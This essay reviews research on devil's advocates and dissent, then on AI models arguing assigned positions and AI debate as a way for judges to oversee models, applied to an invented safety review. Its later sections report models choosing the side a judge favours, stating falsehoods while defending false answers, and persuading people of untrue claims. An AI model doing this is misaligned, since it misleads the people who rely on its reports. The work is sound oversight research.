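People who had faced the sincere dissenter proposed more solutions and did better on a measure of creativity that combined quantity and quality. What participants knew about the devil's advocate's own view made no significant difference. Even when they knew that the devil's advocate believed the assigned position, they did worse than participants who faced a sincere dissenter typing the same words.

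Insincerity alone doesn't easily explain this, because both speakers in that comparison apparently believed what they typed. The only difference was that the experimenter had asked one of them to argue. Nemeth suggests that role-playing doesn't show the courage of open disagreement, and that people engage differently with someone playing a part because they can't change that person's mind. If so, listeners would still discount an appointed devil's advocate who has real doubts.

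It is reasonable to discount an assigned critic's objections somewhat, since the fact that the critic objected is weak evidence of a flaw. But participants knew that one of the devil's advocates really held the assigned view, and the role still made a difference.

Both experiments measured the thoughts listeners had, not whether the dissenter was right. In *Minority Influence Theory* (2010), Nemeth argues that dissent prompts people to think more widely even when the dissenter is wrong. O'Connor and Nemeth (2019), in *Better Than Individuals?*, add that this happens even when the group doesn't value the dissenter. In the water company example, an engineer answering a mistaken complaint about the trainee might reread the test records and notice that the model had no web browser. The critic's precision and recall would not reflect that benefit, because the engineer, not the critic, found the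 flaw.

The experiments can't show how often this would happen. The injury case had no correct award, so the researchers could not tell whether participants were rationalising or had good answers to the devil's advocate. A manager who thinks of reasons to reject a false objection is bolstering the safety argument, but is also right to reject the objection. Nemeth's account also mainly compares devil's advocates with sincere dissenters, whereas an organisation with no sincere dissenter needs to know whether a devil's advocate is better than no dissenter at all.

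### Groups that really disagree

Reading scripted messages may be quite different from arguing with colleagues. In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups, all three members had individually preferred the same option, while in others one disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate. The researchers measured how far each group favoured information that supported its preferred option.

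Real disagreement did more to prevent this bias than a devil's advocate did. Confidence partly explained the result, probably because people become less sure of a choice when a colleague prefers another, and so see more reason to check it.

However, this experiment did not hold the arguments constant. A real dissenter has reasons for preferring another option, whereas a devil's advocate in a unanimous group has to think of objections to the option they favour. Real dissenters may therefore have raised better objections, as well as being taken more seriously.

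A devil's advocate may be more useful when the group already disagrees. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) studied the tendency to keep investing in a losing course of action. Groups of three made several decisions about how to divide money between two alternatives. Escalation fell in groups that both disagreed beforehand and used a devil's advocate. The devil's advocate may have made these groups discuss a disagreement they would otherwise have played down. A company could appoint a devil's advocate when an engineer has doubts about a safety argument but is reluctant to press them.

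In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) tested whether real disagreement leads to correct decisions. Groups of three students chose a pilot for an airline from four candidates. The best candidate had seven strengths and three weaknesses, while each of the others had four strengths and six weaknesses. But most of the best candidate's strengths were each known to only one member, so the group had to pool its knowledge to find the right answer.

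| Preferences before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All three members preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, but all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |

Disagreement helped even when everyone was wrong, although the difference between 7% and 26% only just reached statistical significance. Groups that disagreed talked for an average of 26 minutes, against 15 for groups that agreed, and mentioned more of the available facts. This supports Nemeth's claim that a mistaken dissenter can be useful, but groups did much better when one member was right.

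The researchers formed the groups based on people's existing preferences, which they could not assign at random. They also did not test a devil's advocate. The experiment is therefore good evidence for including people with different views in a review, but it can't show how much of that benefit an assigned critic would provide.

### The case for appointed critics

Management researchers have mostly studied two techniques, devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry. In dialectical inquiry, the critic also presents a rival plan, usually based on opposing assumptions, and the group debates both. In the water company example, a devil's advocate could stop after showing that the tests were inadequate. A critic using dialectical inquiry would have to argue that the model does help novices and explain how they would use it.

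Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that devil's advocacy led to better results than the "expert" approach, in which decision-makers receive a recommendation without a critique. The evidence for dialectical inquiry was less consistent, although Valacich and Schwenk say in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that both techniques improve on expert advice.

Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) compared devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry with consensus discussion. Both techniques led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus discussion did, but members of the consensus groups were happier with their group and accepted its decision more readily. Some dissatisfaction is acceptable in a safety review, but a developer who resents the process may stop cooperating.

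It is less clear which technique is better. Dialectical inquiry produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy in the 1986 study, but *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* (Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, 1994) found the reverse in 25 groups working on a planning task, though the devil's advocacy groups took longer. Devil's advocacy groups whose members were low in cognitive complexity, which roughly means that they saw problems from few angles, made worse recommendations and participated less equally than the other groups.

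Some of the older evidence is also weak. Schweiger and Finger (1984) noted that many comparisons used tasks in which people learn to predict an outcome from several cues, and that the findings were inconclusive. Their own results suggested that the order in which people received the material could matter. Predicting an outcome from cues is very different from finding a hidden assumption in a technical document.

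### Why the results seem to conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers compared with an appointed critic, and what they measured:

| Research | Comparison | Outcome | What did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemeth's injury case | Sincere dissenter, same words | Balance of thoughts | Sincere dissenter |
| Nemeth and colleagues | Sincere dissenter, same words | Number and quality of solutions | Sincere dissenter |
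| Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey | Real disagreement | One-sided information search | Real disagreement |
| Schwenk's meta-analysis | Expert advice without a critique | Task performance | Devil's advocate |
| Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan | Discussion aimed at consensus | Recommendations and assumptions | Devil's advocate and dialectical inquiry |

These results can all be true. A sincere dissenter may be better than an appointed one, and an appointed one better than none, which is roughly the ranking Mill proposed.

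The experiments also gave the critics different opportunities. Nemeth's devil's advocates followed a script, so they could not prepare a stronger critique, and any difference had to come from how participants reacted. In the management studies, a technique could improve the objections, but it also changed the structure of the group's work. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that this structure, rather than the dissent, may have produced some of the benefit. If so, a company might get part of that benefit from a review meeting that simply required the authors to list and defend their assumptions.

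For a safety argument, the quality of assumptions is probably a more relevant outcome than the number of solutions. The water company argument depends on the 40 exercises resembling real attacks, and a critic who exposes this assumption is useful even if the group becomes no more creative.

### When people hear the facts but keep their view

In most of the management studies, every group member received the same information, so a devil's advocate may only have helped them use what they already knew. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006), in *Information Sampling and Group Decision Making*, tested whether assigned advocacy also helps people combine what each of them knows separately.

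The researchers had 84 students in groups of three choose between three options, such as apartments or job candidates, in four successive tasks. In the first three, each member's own information pointed to the wrong option. Half of the groups discussed the options freely. In the other half, each member spent three minutes arguing for each option in turn, regardless of which one they preferred. This format is similar to switch-side debate. The researchers chose it because if only one member knew something damaging about an option and always had to defend that option, the group would never hear about it. An engineer who knows about the pilot study but always has to defend the safety argument is in the same position.

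Groups that rotated sides mentioned 44% of the facts that only one member knew, compared with 38% in the free discussions. They also improved with practice, from 37% in the first task to 49% in the fourth. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) also found that such techniques become more effective as people gain experience with them.

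But the extra facts did not lead to significantly better decisions. Only 7% of decisions in the three misleading tasks were correct across both kinds of group. When most or all members had preferred the same option beforehand, the group nearly always chose it. The study had only 14 groups of each kind, so it could have missed a moderate benefit.

Greitemeyer and colleagues suggest an explanation based on a 2003 experiment in which people read a record of a discussion containing all the relevant facts. Most of those who had already formed a wrong preference kept it, and they judged facts that supported it to be more credible and more important. Most of those with no earlier preference chose correctly. So people can undervalue a true and relevant fact even when there is no devil's advocate to distrust.

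The groups that rotated sides had only 13 minutes per task, about half as long as the disagreeing groups spent on average. The tasks also gave people strong reasons to prefer the wrong option, and in three-quarters of the misleading cases all three members started out in favour of it. We therefore can't conclude from the 7% here and the 26% in the pilot selection experiment that real disagreement works and assigned advocacy doesn't.

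The 2003 result suggests that managers could take an easy precaution by reading both the developer's safety argument and the critique before deciding whether the model is ready. A manager who decides after reading only the safety argument already has a preference when they open the critique.

The value of a critique therefore depends on both how many real flaws it contains and how often people act on them. Suppose an assigned critic finds all three flaws in the water company argument, and the developer has a 50% chance of fixing each one. The developer then fixes 1.5 flaws on average. If a sincere doubter finds one flaw and has a 90% chance of getting it fixed, the average is only 0.9. The assigned critic does better if the developer acts on more than 30% of that critic's objections.

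The sincere doubter might also prompt the developer to look for other problems. In this invented example, the doubter would help more than the appointed dissenter if the developer found and fixed more than 0.6 additional flaws on average as a result. Nemeth's experiments make such an effect plausible, but they do not show how large it would be for real flaws.

### Written, anonymous and outside critiques

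Readers can still discount an appointed dissenter's critique when it is in writing. Nemeth's participants saw only typed messages, yet responded less well to an appointed dissenter than to a sincere one. But Greitemeyer and colleagues cite earlier studies in which individuals made better decisions after having to consider a devil's advocate's written critique. Those studies don't show that readers took the critique as seriously as a sincere one, but they suggest that a critique can help even when readers discount it. The studies also resemble a safety review more closely than a group discussion does, because a manager can study a written objection and check it against the test records.

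Writing may also produce better objections. In an interview with Schlitz in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth describes how the investment firm Finchwood Capital requires a memo arguing against buying a stock after it has decided to buy it. The memo takes several days to write, and the writer then has to answer questions about it. Nemeth considers this about as close to authentic dissent as a firm can get without a real dissenter. But Nemeth offers no evidence that the memos improve Finchwood's investments, and says they mainly help their writers think better. People making a safety argument might therefore gain more from writing such a memo than from receiving one.

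Anonymity could help if people discount critics for having been appointed. *Conviction by Proxy*, a blog post about running meetings, argues that a group should take an anonymous doubt more seriously than a staged one because somebody really holds it. The post presents this as an assumption. Nemeth's second experiment gives some reason to question it, since a devil's advocate did no better when participants knew that the view was sincere. However, listeners may discount an objection because someone was asked to make it, and nobody has asked the anonymous doubter to object.

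If Nemeth is right about courage, anonymity would make dissent less effective. She thinks people start to doubt themselves when someone openly holds another view and persists with it. Readers of an anonymous note can't question its writer or see the writer persist. The note may still be useful when it contains something the authors can check, such as the location of the pilot study. A vague warning that the tests were unfair would be easier to dismiss.

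An outside critic is still an appointed one if the developer hires them to attack the argument. The developer could instead invite someone who already disagrees. Nemeth describes how the Catholic Church, which had abolished the role of devil's advocate in 1983, asked the writer Christopher Hitchens to argue against making Mother Teresa a saint. Hitchens was already a fierce public critic of hers. The Church decided that his argument was irrelevant, but Nemeth suspects that it led to closer scrutiny of the evidence.

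Callard, who defends devil's advocates as a check on group consensus, notes that the pope who made the 1983 change canonised more people than the Church had in the previous four centuries of the process. The Church simplified the whole procedure at the same time, so the increase does not show what the devil's advocate had contributed or whether an invited critic is an adequate replacement. Hitchens argued his own view instead of playing a part, which may have made people take him more seriously, but a known opponent is also easy to dismiss as biased.

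## Do AI models argue differently for positions they do not hold?

Colleagues can ask an appointed human critic what they really think. They can ask an AI model too, but its answer may depend on how the question is worded, and it is unclear whether that answer amounts to a belief. Researchers have still compared how models argue for and against the answers they usually give. In the main experiment, models won more debates when they defended their usual answer, though this may be because the judge already agreed with that answer. Models also sometimes abandon an assigned position when the facts seem to be against it.

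### Finding out what a model believes

To identify a model's prior belief, researchers usually ask it the same question several times and in different words before assigning it a side. If the answer stays the same, they treat it as the model's prior belief. Carro and colleagues started with 300 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military is likely to use for mass destruction. They asked four models each question five times, took each model's most common answer, and then tried paraphrased versions. They dropped every question on which paraphrasing changed any model's answer, which left 145.

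The models' responses hardly varied when the wording stayed the same. Their average entropy was between 0.01 and 0.02, on a scale from 0 (always the same response) to about 1.10 (three responses equally often). But the selection removed more than half of the questions, including those on which a model had no settled view. A safety argument is likely to contain many questions of that kind, such as how closely 40 exercises resemble real attacks.

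Carro and colleagues call their measure relatively weak and describe two stricter standards. One requires a model's beliefs to be accurate as well as consistent, which nobody can check on a question with no right answer. The other asks whether the model keeps defending its position when someone argues against it. Consistency can also come from training. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) rewarded a model for winning contests between moral arguments, with the model itself as judge, and concludes that such training can make moral judgements more consistent without making them better. The evidence on consistency is also mixed. *MillStone* (2025) cites some research in which models' political answers depended heavily on the form of the question, and other research in which large models gave consistent value judgements across paraphrases and languages.

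*Bias in the Mirror* (Rennard, Xypolopoulos and Vazirgiannis, 2025) tested whether argument changes the answers a model gives consistently. Two copies of a model debated statements, most of them from a political quiz, and a third copy rated its agreement with each statement from −10 to 10 before and after reading the debate. The table gives the average change in rating, in points, for some of the models.

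| Model | Variation when asked again | Shift after rewording | Shift after a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 72B | 0.89 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Mistral Large | 1.30 | 0.50 | 1.85 |
| GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.09 | 2.49 |
| Llama 70B | 0.18 | 0.28 | 3.45 |
| Llama 7B | 0.09 | 0.34 | 8.82 |

The smaller Llama model gave almost the same rating each time it was asked, but its rating moved by nearly 9 points after one debate. A consistency test would therefore not detect how much argument can shift its position. Debates often pushed a model further in the direction it already leaned, so not every shift means that a model switched sides. In the published prompts, the copy that agreed with the statement spoke last, which may have given it an advantage.

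Models can also be swayed by arguments they wrote for answers they reject. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) told seven models to argue for wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. In a new session, each model answered the same question, and if it was right, the researchers showed it the argument for a wrong answer. The most stable model abandoned 17.5% of its correct answers and the least stable abandoned 97.3%. Every model abandoned more correct answers when told that it had written the argument, with an average increase of 7 percentage points. Trouche and colleagues found that people are similarly lenient towards their own explanations.

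A model that changes its answer may not have changed its belief. *Silent Dissent* (2026) had scripted participants unanimously give a wrong answer to a two-step question, such as naming the capital of the country where someone was born. Some models adopted the wrong answer, but researchers could often still detect the intermediate fact behind the original answer, such as the country of birth, in the models' internal activity. So what a model states, what it can be argued into stating, and what it represents internally can all differ. "Prior belief" is best read here as shorthand for a stable answer.

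### Debates about moral questions

Carro and colleagues used their 145 questions to test whether these stable answers affect how well a model debates. The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, all older than today's leading models. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates. Every pair debated every question, and each debater had three turns of about 200 words.

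In simultaneous debates, neither debater could see what the other was writing in the current round. Each of the six pairs debated each question twice, swapping sides, and the judge read each debate with the arguments in both orders, giving 24 verdicts per question. In sequential debates, one debater chose a side, and its opponent got the other side and could read the latest argument before replying. The second debater won significantly more often than chance in five of the six pairings, so the simultaneous debates are the fairer test.

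All four models that Carro and colleagues tested were more persuasive when they defended their prior belief. Each model had a higher Elo rating when it argued for that belief than when it argued against it. On the Elo scale, which is also used in chess, a debater rated 100 points above its opponent should win about 64% of their debates. Consultants, who argued without an opponent, also won more often when they defended their prior belief, whether or not they had chosen the side.

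However, when GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments that the same model had written for opposite sides of a question, it tended to rate the argument against the model's prior belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. GPT-5-chat did not know which side the model favoured. It also found the arguments against the model's belief slightly more attacking. In the test Carro and colleagues report, it picked the argument for the model's own view as the less attacking one about 54% of the time.

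Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes people more mental effort and often produces longer, more elaborate stories, which readers may mistake for better arguments. They accept this may not apply to AI models. Another explanation is that the less popular side of a dilemma needs more argument. One question was whether a judge should take a bribe to let a defendant go. A debater can oppose the bribe in a sentence, but has to find reasons and examples to defend it. The ratings also did not measure whether the evidence was true, so an argument could score well because of facts the model had made up.

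### Did the judge already agree?

Carro and colleagues interpret the win rates as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But for each question, the judge picked the same stance in an average of 84.5% of its verdicts in simultaneous debates, regardless of which models argued which side. Tossing a coin 24 times would give about 58% on this measure, because one side usually comes up more often by chance. The figure was 85.9% in sequential debates and 77.7% in consultancies.

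The debaters also seem to have agreed with one another on many of the questions, since Carro and colleagues could group the dilemmas by the principle the models put first, such as obeying the law over keeping a promise. If the judge shared those priorities, a debater defending its own belief was usually defending the judge's belief too. If all the models and the judge agreed on every question, debaters would win 84.5% of the time when they defended their belief and 15.5% when they opposed it, even if they argued both sides equally well.

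The judge may instead have been consistent because one side had the better case, which would also explain the wins without any difference in how the models argued. Carro and colleagues think the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role, but they did not measure those beliefs.

Later work by the same group shows that an AI judge's starting view can strongly affect its verdict. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. They instructed the judge, Claude Sonnet 4, to hold either a true or a false general belief about the topic. After reading the debates, the judge chose the correct claim 93% of the time with the true belief and 8% with the false one. Instructed beliefs may affect a judge more than beliefs it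 already has, and some other models changed their verdicts more readily. Still, the result shows that verdicts can be very lopsided even when the debaters are equally capable.

A better test would keep the side and the judge the same. Researchers could find questions on which two models disagree, have both argue for the same answer, and see whether the judge sides more often with the model that believes that answer.

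Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, did something close to this with people. Participants answered reasoning questions, and some of them then had to persuade another participant of an assigned answer by text chat. In the final round, they succeeded 50% of the time when the assigned answer was their own and 48% when it was not. The overall figures hide a difference between true and false answers:

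| Final-round success of human persuaders | Assigned answer was true | Assigned answer was false |
|---|---|---|
| They had chosen it themselves | 56% | 43% |
| They had chosen the other answer | 74% | 26% |

People did worst when they defended a false answer they disbelieved. But they did best when they defended the true answer to a question they had originally got wrong, so believing a position was not a general advantage. There were only 123 of these conversations, and the pattern in the final round was borderline statistically significant.

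GPT-5 took the same role in other conversations and succeeded 78% of the time with true answers and 63% with false ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers did not measure its prior beliefs, although it probably knew many of the answers. Defending a false answer had a much clearer effect on what models wrote. Across the four experiments, they made false statements in 94% of conversations when they defended a false answer and 7% when they defended a true one. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) also reports that models can persuade people of falsehoods. A judge therefore can't rely on a model to argue unconvincingly when its case is bad.

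### Letting the model choose a side

In open debate, which some researchers use, the first debater chooses which answer to defend, so it should not have to argue against its prior belief. Carro and colleagues found that this choice depended on what the model knew about the judge. Before sequential debates and consultancies, they told the model about a judge whose character conflicted with its belief. For instance, a model that put professional duty above revenge might face a vindictive judge who favoured vigilante justice. Models then often chose the side that the judge would presumably prefer. Without a description of the judge, they rarely departed from their prior belief.

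The OpenAI models changed sides more often when they expected an opponent, while the other two did so less often. This makes it hard to predict whether adding an opponent would keep a model closer to its own view.

Carro and colleagues describe these choices as sycophantic, but the model had instructions to convince the judge and win. Choosing the side the judge already favours is a sensible way to do that, and doesn't show that the model's belief had changed. The judges described to the model were also fictional, since the model that gave the actual verdicts had instructions to be objective.

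The same thing could happen in a safety review. Suppose a developer asks a model whether it would rather attack or defend the water company argument, and adds that the manager it has to persuade is eager to launch. The model may choose to defend an argument it would otherwise have called unsound. It would be safer to ask for the model's view in a separate session, without mentioning the manager or a contest.

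### Abandoning an assigned role

Assigning a side removes that choice, but the model may not keep to that side. *When Roles Fail* (Dietrich, 2026) measured role fidelity, which is how far a model keeps to its assigned stance, in a system that assesses political statements, such as the claim that rent control makes housing less affordable for new tenants. Three advocates, one critical, one balanced and one charitable, each assess a statement with the help of a fact-check. Another AI model, Mistral Large, then classifies each advocate's text by whether it tries to support the statement, undermine it or do neither.

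The main test used 30 statements, with five attempts at each. The critical advocate kept its role in 80% of cases and the balanced advocate in 89%, but the charitable advocate did so in only 10%. That last figure partly reflects conflicting instructions, because the system also told the advocates that the fact-check always took priority. Dietrich therefore rewrote the charitable instructions to ask for the valid core of a statement even when the facts contradicted it, and ran a separate test of the critical role. The advocates also rated each statement's factual quality themselves:

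| Advocate's factual rating | Charitable role kept (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | Critical role kept (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | no cases | 22 of 22 |
| −1 (selectively distorted) | 0 of 71 | 78% of 72 |
| 0 (opinion or unverifiable) | 18 of 35 | 0 of 2 |
| +1 (largely plausible) | 40 of 40 | 0 of 32 |
| +2 (factually verified) | 4 of 4 | 0 of 22 |

The critical advocate kept its role in only about half of cases in this separate test, compared with 80% in the main one. It never kept its role when it rated a statement as neutral or better. Overall role fidelity therefore depends heavily on how many statements are false.

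The charitable advocate failed every time it had to defend a distorted statement (rated −1), and the critical advocate failed every time it had to attack a plausible one. Dietrich concludes that the charitable role is harder to keep, because the critical advocate usually succeeded at −1, but a low rating makes the critic's job easier.

The ratings are also weak evidence of why the advocates failed. Each advocate produced its own rating along with its text, so a model that wrote an approving assessment would be expected to give a good rating too. The table may mostly show that the ratings matched the text. Independent ratings of each statement would better test whether the facts made the advocates abandon their roles.

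Another problem is that the AI classifier, Mistral Large, classified some of its own texts. Dietrich chose it partly because it was not one of the original advocates, but then also tried it as the charitable advocate. It stayed in that role in 67% of cases, compared with 39% for Claude, but its own classifications may have made the comparison too favourable to it. When Mistral Large failed, it usually became neutral, whereas Claude more often argued against the statement it was supposed to defend, which is worse for a judge who expects to hear both sides.

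Other researchers have had to work around models that would not keep to a side. In their 2026 experiment, Carro and colleagues required each debater to follow a consistent line of reasoning, because they thought that models trained to be truthful might otherwise defend the same position in different words. Jones and colleagues dropped from their last experiment six questions on which models had most often conceded to the other person. These are reasonable ways to produce a proper debate, but the results will overstate how well models argue for assigned positions without such precautions.

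### Attacking a sound safety argument or defending a weak one

Suppose the water company developer repeats the tests with the missing tools, chooses the exercises fairly, and adds safeguards that stop novices from breaking in. The safety argument is now sound, and the developer tells a model to attack it. If the model behaves like Dietrich's critical advocate, it may write an approving review instead.

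This makes it a less faithful critic but possibly a more informative one. Suppose the manager thinks that 30% of safety arguments are unsound, and a model keeps attacking 95% of the unsound arguments but gives up on half of the sound ones. If it keeps attacking an argument, the probability that the argument is unsound rises to about 45%. If it gives up, the probability falls to about 4%. A perfectly faithful critic would attack every argument, so the probability would stay at 30%.

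The figures are invented and depend on the assumption that the model can usually tell sound arguments from unsound ones. If the reassuring comparison with the trainee convinces the critic that the original argument is sound, the critic may stop before it reaches the pilot study, as a neutral reviewer might. Managers should therefore be cautious about treating an approving review as good news unless the critic has caught similar flaws before.

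If the model keeps attacking the sound argument, its objections may be clear and detailed, but some may rest on invented facts. The quality ratings in the moral debates suggest that good writing isn't evidence that a model agrees with what it writes.

Defending the original, flawed argument creates the opposite risk. A model assigned to defend it might read about the pilot study and concede, or even join the attack. That would help if the model had understood the study, but if it had misread it, the judge would hear the same mistake from both sides. The defender might also keep to its role and persuade a judge who already wanted to launch.

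A developer can reduce these risks by asking several models whether the safety argument is sound before assigning sides. If they disagree, the developer can choose a critic that doubts the argument and a defender that accepts it, so that neither has to argue against its usual answer. If they all think the argument is sound, the developer has to assign one of them to attack it. The developer should then record that the critic originally approved of the argument, and check whether it searched the whole document or only wrote a few objections to satisfy the instruction.

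## Do opposed AI debaters help a judge find the truth?

If a model can defend a false answer fluently, a judge who hears only that model may believe it. AI debate adds a second model that wins by exposing the falsehood. In recent experiments, people's answers became more accurate after they read a debate, but not after a single model argued for a randomly assigned answer. But the improvements were modest, and many AI judges did not improve. The debaters' style of argument also affected people's verdicts.

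### Why a lie should be harder to defend

An example from Irving and colleagues illustrates the hypothesis that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Suppose a model states how many primes there are below a million, and the judge has no time to count them. The model must also state how many are in the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the opponent points out which. The debaters then split that half in the same way. After about 20 steps, they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

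A judge limited to fairly short computations could use debate to settle any question in PSPACE, a very large class of problems that includes perfect play in many board games. But this result from complexity theory assumes perfect debaters and a judge who never misjudges a simple step. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy, and they worry that people might reject a sound argument because it contradicts what they already believe.

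In the original game, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so the theory does not require anyone to defend a false answer. Irving and colleagues saw this as an advantage over courtrooms and debating tournaments, because it avoids deliberately training a model to deceive. But in an experiment, two honest debaters might agree, and the judge would never see a lie refuted. Most experiments therefore assign one debater the false answer and check whether it can win.

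Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge, a simple image classifier, saw only six pixels, which the two debaters took turns to reveal. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge identified 59.4% of digits from random pixels and 88.9% from pixels the debaters chose. The higher figure depended on the liar naming its false digit in advance. When the liar could change its answer during the game, the honest debater won only 74.4% of the time. A critic who has to commit to a specific objection may likewise be easier to prove wrong than one who can keep changing it. However, the debaters could not lie about the pixels, so the experiment tested selective use of evidence, not false statements about it.

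### Flaws that neither debater can find

The prime-counting debate works only if the opponent can tell which half is wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses the case where the opponent can't. Suppose a number is the product of two enormous primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. At least one of those claims is false, but the opponent would have to factor the number to find out which, and there is no known efficient way to do that. Both debaters know that the argument is flawed, but neither can show the judge where the flaw is.

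This is called the obfuscated arguments problem, and it also affects people. Michael and colleagues describe debates that Barnes and Christiano ran in 2020, mostly on simple physics questions with counterintuitive answers. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, obfuscated arguments emerged naturally in that work. A developer might produce one unintentionally. If a safety argument rests on 200 narrow claims, a critic who has read the pilot study may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to say which claim is wrong.

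Brown-Cohen and colleagues' solution changes the critic's job. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover picks a claim whose probability it thinks is wrong, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and breaks that claim down further. At the last step, a person checks a claim directly. The prover gains when it correctly predicts the direction of the estimator's error, and gains more when the error is larger.

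Suppose one claim in 100 is false and neither model can tell which. The estimator gives each claim a 99% chance of being true. The prover will almost certainly pick a true claim, and it gains very little because the estimate for that claim was only one percentage point too low. The estimator can therefore defeat the argument without finding the flaw. It is still the prover's opponent, but it does best by giving accurate probabilities rather than defending an assigned answer.

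However, an estimator can also defeat a sound argument by doubting many of its claims slightly. The proof that an honest prover can win therefore covers only stable arguments, in which small doubts about the parts cannot add up to a large doubt about the whole. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever the probability that each part is wrong is at most *ε*, the probability that the conclusion is wrong is at most *ρ* × *ε*. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies support a drug. If two-thirds of the studies do, *ρ* is 4.

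By the same definition, *ρ* is 7 for the safety case fragment that Barrett and colleagues worked through, because all seven of its components must hold and their risks can add up. The honest prover's guaranteed payoff is 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of levels in the breakdown. With three levels, that is 1/256 when *ρ* is 4 and 1/2,401 when *ρ* is 7. A smaller payoff requires a more precise estimator for the result to be meaningful, and the computation in the proof grows with the square of that precision.

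If a true claim has no stable argument, the procedure rejects it. Rejecting a true claim is safer than accepting a false one, but it could harm a developer whose system is safe. The theorem is also sensitive to how stability is defined. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in an earlier preprint's main result, which came from that preprint's definition.

### Assigned answers and chosen answers

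Early experiments with language models mostly used questions about a text that the judge could not read. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), judges were more accurate and better calibrated after debate than after consultancy, in which the consultant again defended the wrong answer half the time.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that consultancy has the same structure as much ordinary use of AI, where a person decides whether to accept one model's answer. But consultancy assigns the model an answer at random, which doesn't happen in ordinary use. Fabien Roger therefore proposed open consultancy in 2024, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend. If true answers are easier to defend, even a model trained only to be convincing should tend to choose them.

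*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared the assigned and open versions of both procedures on nine sets of questions covering reading, mathematics, coding, logic and images. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were the same model or weaker ones, all now more than two years old.

Debate beat consultancy on every set of questions when the researchers assigned the answers. But assigning answers puts the consultant at a large disadvantage, because it must argue for the wrong one half the time. On the reading questions, the model chose the right answer 88% of the time when it could pick for itself. A judge who believed everything it said would score 88% in open consultancy, where the model picks, but 50% with assigned answers.

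Comparing debate with a judge who answers alone avoids this problem, but the results were weaker. When the debaters could see a text that the judge could not, debate helped all but the weakest judge, though letting the judge read the text worked better. When nothing was hidden from the judge, debate helped weaker judges little or not at all. A judge as capable as the debaters did worse on text questions after a debate than on its own.

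The open versions differed mainly in which mistakes the judge made. In open consultancy, the judge tended to believe the consultant whether its chosen answer was right or wrong. In open debate, the judge was much better at rejecting wrong choices and somewhat worse at accepting right ones. If the model is right 88% of the time, each percentage point of accuracy lost on its right answers cancels about seven points gained on its wrong ones (0.88/0.12 ≈ 7.3). This helps explain why open consultancy had the higher overall accuracy on the reading questions. But accepting an unsound safety argument may do far more harm than rejecting a sound one. If so, debate could be the better choice despite its lower accuracy.

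Kenton and colleagues reused the assigned debates and consultancies, and labelled an answer as chosen if the model gave the same answer when asked directly. No model in these experiments chose its side. The open and assigned debates therefore differ only in one debater's label, and the judge's overall accuracy should be the same in both. The comparison shows how judges respond to answers that a model would have picked, but not whether a model argues differently when it can choose.

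Kenton and colleagues found some support for the idea that lying is harder than arguing for the truth, since every debater they tested was more persuasive when assigned the correct answer. However, this advantage did not clearly grow as the debaters became more skilled, and a judge would need it to grow when the debaters are much more capable than the judge.

### Judges with strong opinions

People who judge a safety argument may already have a view. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half of whom accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and half of whom were sceptical. The participants judged whether factual claims were true, such as that home-made cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. They questioned two copies of GPT-4o that argued opposite sides in 448 sessions, and a single consultant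 with an assigned answer in another 448.

Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Among people with mainstream views, final accuracy was about 15 percentage points higher with debate. Among sceptics, whose general beliefs were less accurate to begin with, the difference was only 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

The consultancy results show what a single assigned advocate can do:

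| Judge's first answer | Answer the consultant defended | Judges who ended up right |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 89.6% |
| Right | Wrong | 49.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 74.7% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 18.9% |

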